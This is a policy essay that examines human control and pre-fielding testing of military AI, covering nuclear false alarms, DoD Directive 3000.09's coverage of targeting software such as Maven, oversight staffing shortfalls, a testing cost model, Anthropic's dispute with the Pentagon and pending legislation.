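An algorithm might also recognize a harmless event sooner. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of its training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible flight paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. An algorithm trained on many earlier tests might have identified this launch as a test faster than people did, though it would also have to recognize an attack disguised as a test.

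This case for software is strong if armed forces give their leaders the minutes it saves. But they might use that time to launch sooner, or an opponent might fear that they will. The benefit also depends on keeping the sources independent. A model that combines every sensor into one assessment could remove the disagreement between sources that exposed the error in 1979.

Too much suspicion also carries risks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff busy tracing false data would still have recognized a real attack. An enemy could exploit this distraction by sending false data before attacking.

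### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

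These commitments usefully rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they do much less to restrict the software that produces the warning, ranks the options or estimates the enemy's intentions. The 2022 wording comes closest to covering that software because it includes "informing" the decision, but it doesn't specify which actions are critical or how much a person has to check. The commitments also don't cover conventional systems, which could start fighting that later turns nuclear.

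A person can be formally in control and still have very little to decide. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, could pass launch orders to missiles if it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a deep bunker still had to act, but the system had already determined most of what they needed to know.

People also made every important decision in 1979 and 1980, so today's promises would not have ruled out those false alarms. In June 1980, an officer who doubted the number on the screen could call NORAD, whose staff could check their sensors. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* discusses what would happen if the screen showed an AI system's assessment instead of a number. The officer could still call NORAD, but the staff there might not know how the system had reached its assessment.

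## What do the rules require before fielding, and are they enforced?

The strictest American rules apply to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Software that recommends targets to an officer is subject to looser rules and may fall outside the weapons rules. Enforcement is doubtful because the offices that should check compliance are short of staff or face large budget cuts.

### Directive 3000.09

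The main American policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 and the latest public one in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If an officer picks out a column of tanks and fires a missile that homes in on one of them, the missile is semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific group. If the officer instead sends the missile to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous.

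Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. This exemption covers most of what Aegis and Patriot do.

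The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate testing requirements, which apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and a simulator can't establish that by itself.

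The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" and assigns an undersecretary to oversee the creation of minimum reliability thresholds. One service could therefore decide that two exercises are enough while another requires 60.

The directive gives simulation a larger role after the first operational test. When engineers change the software, testers must use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" to check that critical safety features still work. Simulation suits this task because the question is narrow and testers can compare the new version with the old one.

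The rules for later changes are harder to apply to AI agents. The director of operational testing can require additional tests for each new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. An agent's memory arguably fits that definition, so a literal reading could require a new test whenever the agent saves a note to its memory, which is more testing than any headquarters could manage.

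### Does it cover software that recommends targets?

The directive can be read as covering Maven or as excluding it. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven carries no weapon and shows officers a map and ranked lists. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators and prioritize the selected ones. Maven does much of this, and it sends fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. The directive might therefore cover a ranking algorithm inside a rocket launcher but not the same algorithm on a server at headquarters.

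| System | Senior review | Testing duties under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that selects and attacks trucks by itself | Yes, twice | Yes |
| Patriot firing at missiles under supervision | No | Yes |
| A rocket launcher that points out targets to its operator | No | Yes |
| Maven, if it counts as part of a weapon system | No | Yes |
| Maven, if it counts as separate software | No | No |
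| Software that plans supplies or campaigns | No | No |

Software outside the directive must still meet other requirements. The law of war applies to every strike, and federal law requires operational tests for major weapon programs. But if Maven is separate software, nobody can cite the directive to ask for the results of a test against an adaptive enemy. Even for weapons the directive covers, the director of operational testing approves test plans only for major programs and others designated for the office's oversight.

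The categories also depend on who formally selects the target. If officers approve every recommendation without reading it, an operator still formally selects the targets, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A military can therefore delegate targeting decisions in practice while avoiding the strictest part of the policy.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could reasonably be read as ruling out approving everything unread. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

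CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain, the linked programs that lead from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring Maven under the testing requirements. The definition would need limits, or a weather program that helps planners could count as a weapon too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a smaller change. It argues that people routinely confuse the existing categories and that the Pentagon should tighten their definitions.

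### The overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, to update the directive and ordered it to review the policy every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to be public. The 2023 text is therefore still the best available guide, though the Pentagon may have replaced it without publishing the new version.

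The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires them to test, evaluate, validate and verify AI across the whole national security enterprise, which is broad enough to include Maven and planning software. Officials had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for doing so. Common methods would make it much easier to compare systems, but the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate". It creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

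Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick rewrite would put troops and allies at risk. In a June 12 letter, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment.

### Legal reviews and NATO

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires countries to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Targeting software fits more easily under "means or method of warfare" than under "weapon system", so Article 36 may cover software that the American directive does not. Article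 36 doesn't require governments to publish their reviews.

A legal review of targeting software can be no more reliable than the test results it is based on. A lawyer can learn the size of a missile's explosion from its specifications, but finding out how often a neural network mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier requires testing it.

Callahan suggests testing whether planning software follows proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Testers could give it a command post next to a school and see whether it proposes a smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a way to disable the post without explosives, and whether it advises against the strike when the likely harm is too great. This would be a useful test of the software's recommendations, but the testers would be giving it the school's location.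 The problem in Minab was probably that the targeting records didn't show where the school was.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. According to Callahan, it has six principles, including lawfulness and reliability, and aims for a verifiable testing framework. These principles give the allies a common vocabulary but don't specify how many errors Poland should accept from its new version of Maven.

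### Who checks?

In 2022, the Pentagon gave its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of the ten posts authorized for this work, according to a report GAO published on October 14. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

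The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

The same office is responsible for accelerating AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. One advantage of combining the two jobs is that people who know a project well can correct it early. But when the office is short of staff, it will probably neglect the job that slows down the other.

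The services run their own tests, so unfilled posts don't prove that any particular system is unsafe. But officials acknowledge that AI projects don't always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and tools for seeing through camouflage.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has also shrunk. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, and the Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. No operational test of Maven or Agent Network appears to be public, although the Pentagon promised to evaluate Agent Network rigorously.

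Outside researchers have done little to fill the gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted studies that benchmark language models, or score them on a standard set of tasks. The number grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent of the studies concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public archive, so it leaves out classified tests and companies' private work. Still, commanders will find very little published evidence on whether a model can plan a river crossing, for example.

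CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. The headline results of the DASH trials lack this comparison. CSIS has an interest in the idea because it wants to build a set of defense benchmarks itself.

### The case for fielding early

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a 30-day target for new models and treats slow adoption as a danger in itself. The White House memorandum provides much of the reasoning, arguing that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce civilian harm. It adds that earlier bureaucracy slowed adoption while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight.

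The argument about lives is serious. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a week and its staff choose the wrong target in five. New software would probably reduce that to two, but if the software has a hidden fault, it would raise the number to 15 until somebody noticed. A four-week test would certainly reveal the fault, and staff would keep using the old method in the meantime.

If the software is good, the test costs 4 × 3 = 12 wrong strikes that the force could have avoided. If the software is faulty, the test prevents 10 wrong strikes for every week that the fault would have gone unnoticed. Let *q* be the chance that the software is good and *D* the number of weeks the fault would otherwise last. Testing first prevents more wrong strikes than it costs if:

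(1 − *q*) × 10*D* > 12*q*

| Chance that the software is good | Test first if a fault would last longer than |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | about 1 week |
| 90 percent | about 11 weeks |
| 99 percent | about 119 weeks |

Defenders of speed are therefore right about software that already has strong evidence behind it or whose faults show up quickly. A wrong forecast of fuel use becomes obvious within days, when the trucks run short or come back full. Combat also reveals faults that testers wouldn't have thought of, such as the trouble Maven's models had with snow in Ukraine.

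Speed is much harder to justify for target nomination. If a strike destroys a fuel truck that was nominated as a launcher, nobody may ever learn of the mistake, so a fault could easily last longer than 11 weeks. Campaign plans have a similar problem, because staff can always blame a bad result on the enemy or the weather.

The calculation also shows that a test is a waste of time if it can't reveal the fault. If the software is good, a four-week simulator trial leads to 12 more wrong strikes because it delays the software's use, and if the software is faulty, such a trial prevents none. Testers who want commanders to wait should be able to explain which faults their test would find.

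The argument about rivals depends on whether the software works. An enemy who fields a similar system a year earlier may gain a real advantage if it works, but if it doesn't, the enemy's haste is no reason to copy the mistake. Testers argue, in part, that nobody can tell whether it works without testing it. CSIS warns that the Pentagon could build a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster".

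Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. Missile defense mostly falls in the first group, and a crew that waits for better software could lose its ship. But the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft showed that airspace can be confusing too.

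Ramos led a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. During a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill.

The story is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a person made the mistake with more information than most platoon leaders have. It's better evidence for another of Ramos's points, that software which compares sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have helped. A force has good reason to field such software early, provided staff don't treat the absence of a flag as confirmation.

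### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about who decides whether a model is reliable enough for a task. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

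Amodei objected to how current models perform, so better models and good test results could resolve his objection. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't resolve it, because a use can be lawful in principle and still be a bad idea with a particular model. The Pentagon also has a reasonable point that commanders are responsible for what happens in a war and can't plan around software that a company might withdraw halfway through.

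In the June memorandum, Trump sided with the commanders and ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The article says the dispute with Anthropic was ongoing when Trump signed the memorandum.

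Part of this rule helps testers by preventing a supplier from quietly replacing the model they tested. But because suppliers have millions of other users, they may be the first to discover a serious fault. They can warn the Pentagon, which then has to judge whether the model is still safe. With the suppliers' own limits gone, the Pentagon's testers become the main protection against using a model for something it can't do reliably.

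### What Congress may add

Congress could put some of these rules into law so that a defense secretary couldn't rewrite them. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It would also require autonomous and AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records could have helped investigators determine what part Maven played in Minab.

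The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially valuable because near misses are more common than disasters and people can report them before anyone has died. But the repository will work only if units report their mistakes, and they may not if commanders use the reports to punish them.

The draft drew on several other proposals. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Whether any of this applies to Maven depends, as with the directive, on which software the final law covers.

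Congress still seemed undecided in late October. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong safeguards in the defense bill. Four days later, Price's (2026) *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* reported that Congress was considering at least some safeguards while Hegseth sped up the adoption of drones and AI. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have also written to defense officials about the possibility that weak governance led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

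Under the Senate draft, DOT&E would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If Congress also accepts the Pentagon's budget request, the office will have to do this extra work with a third of its former funding.
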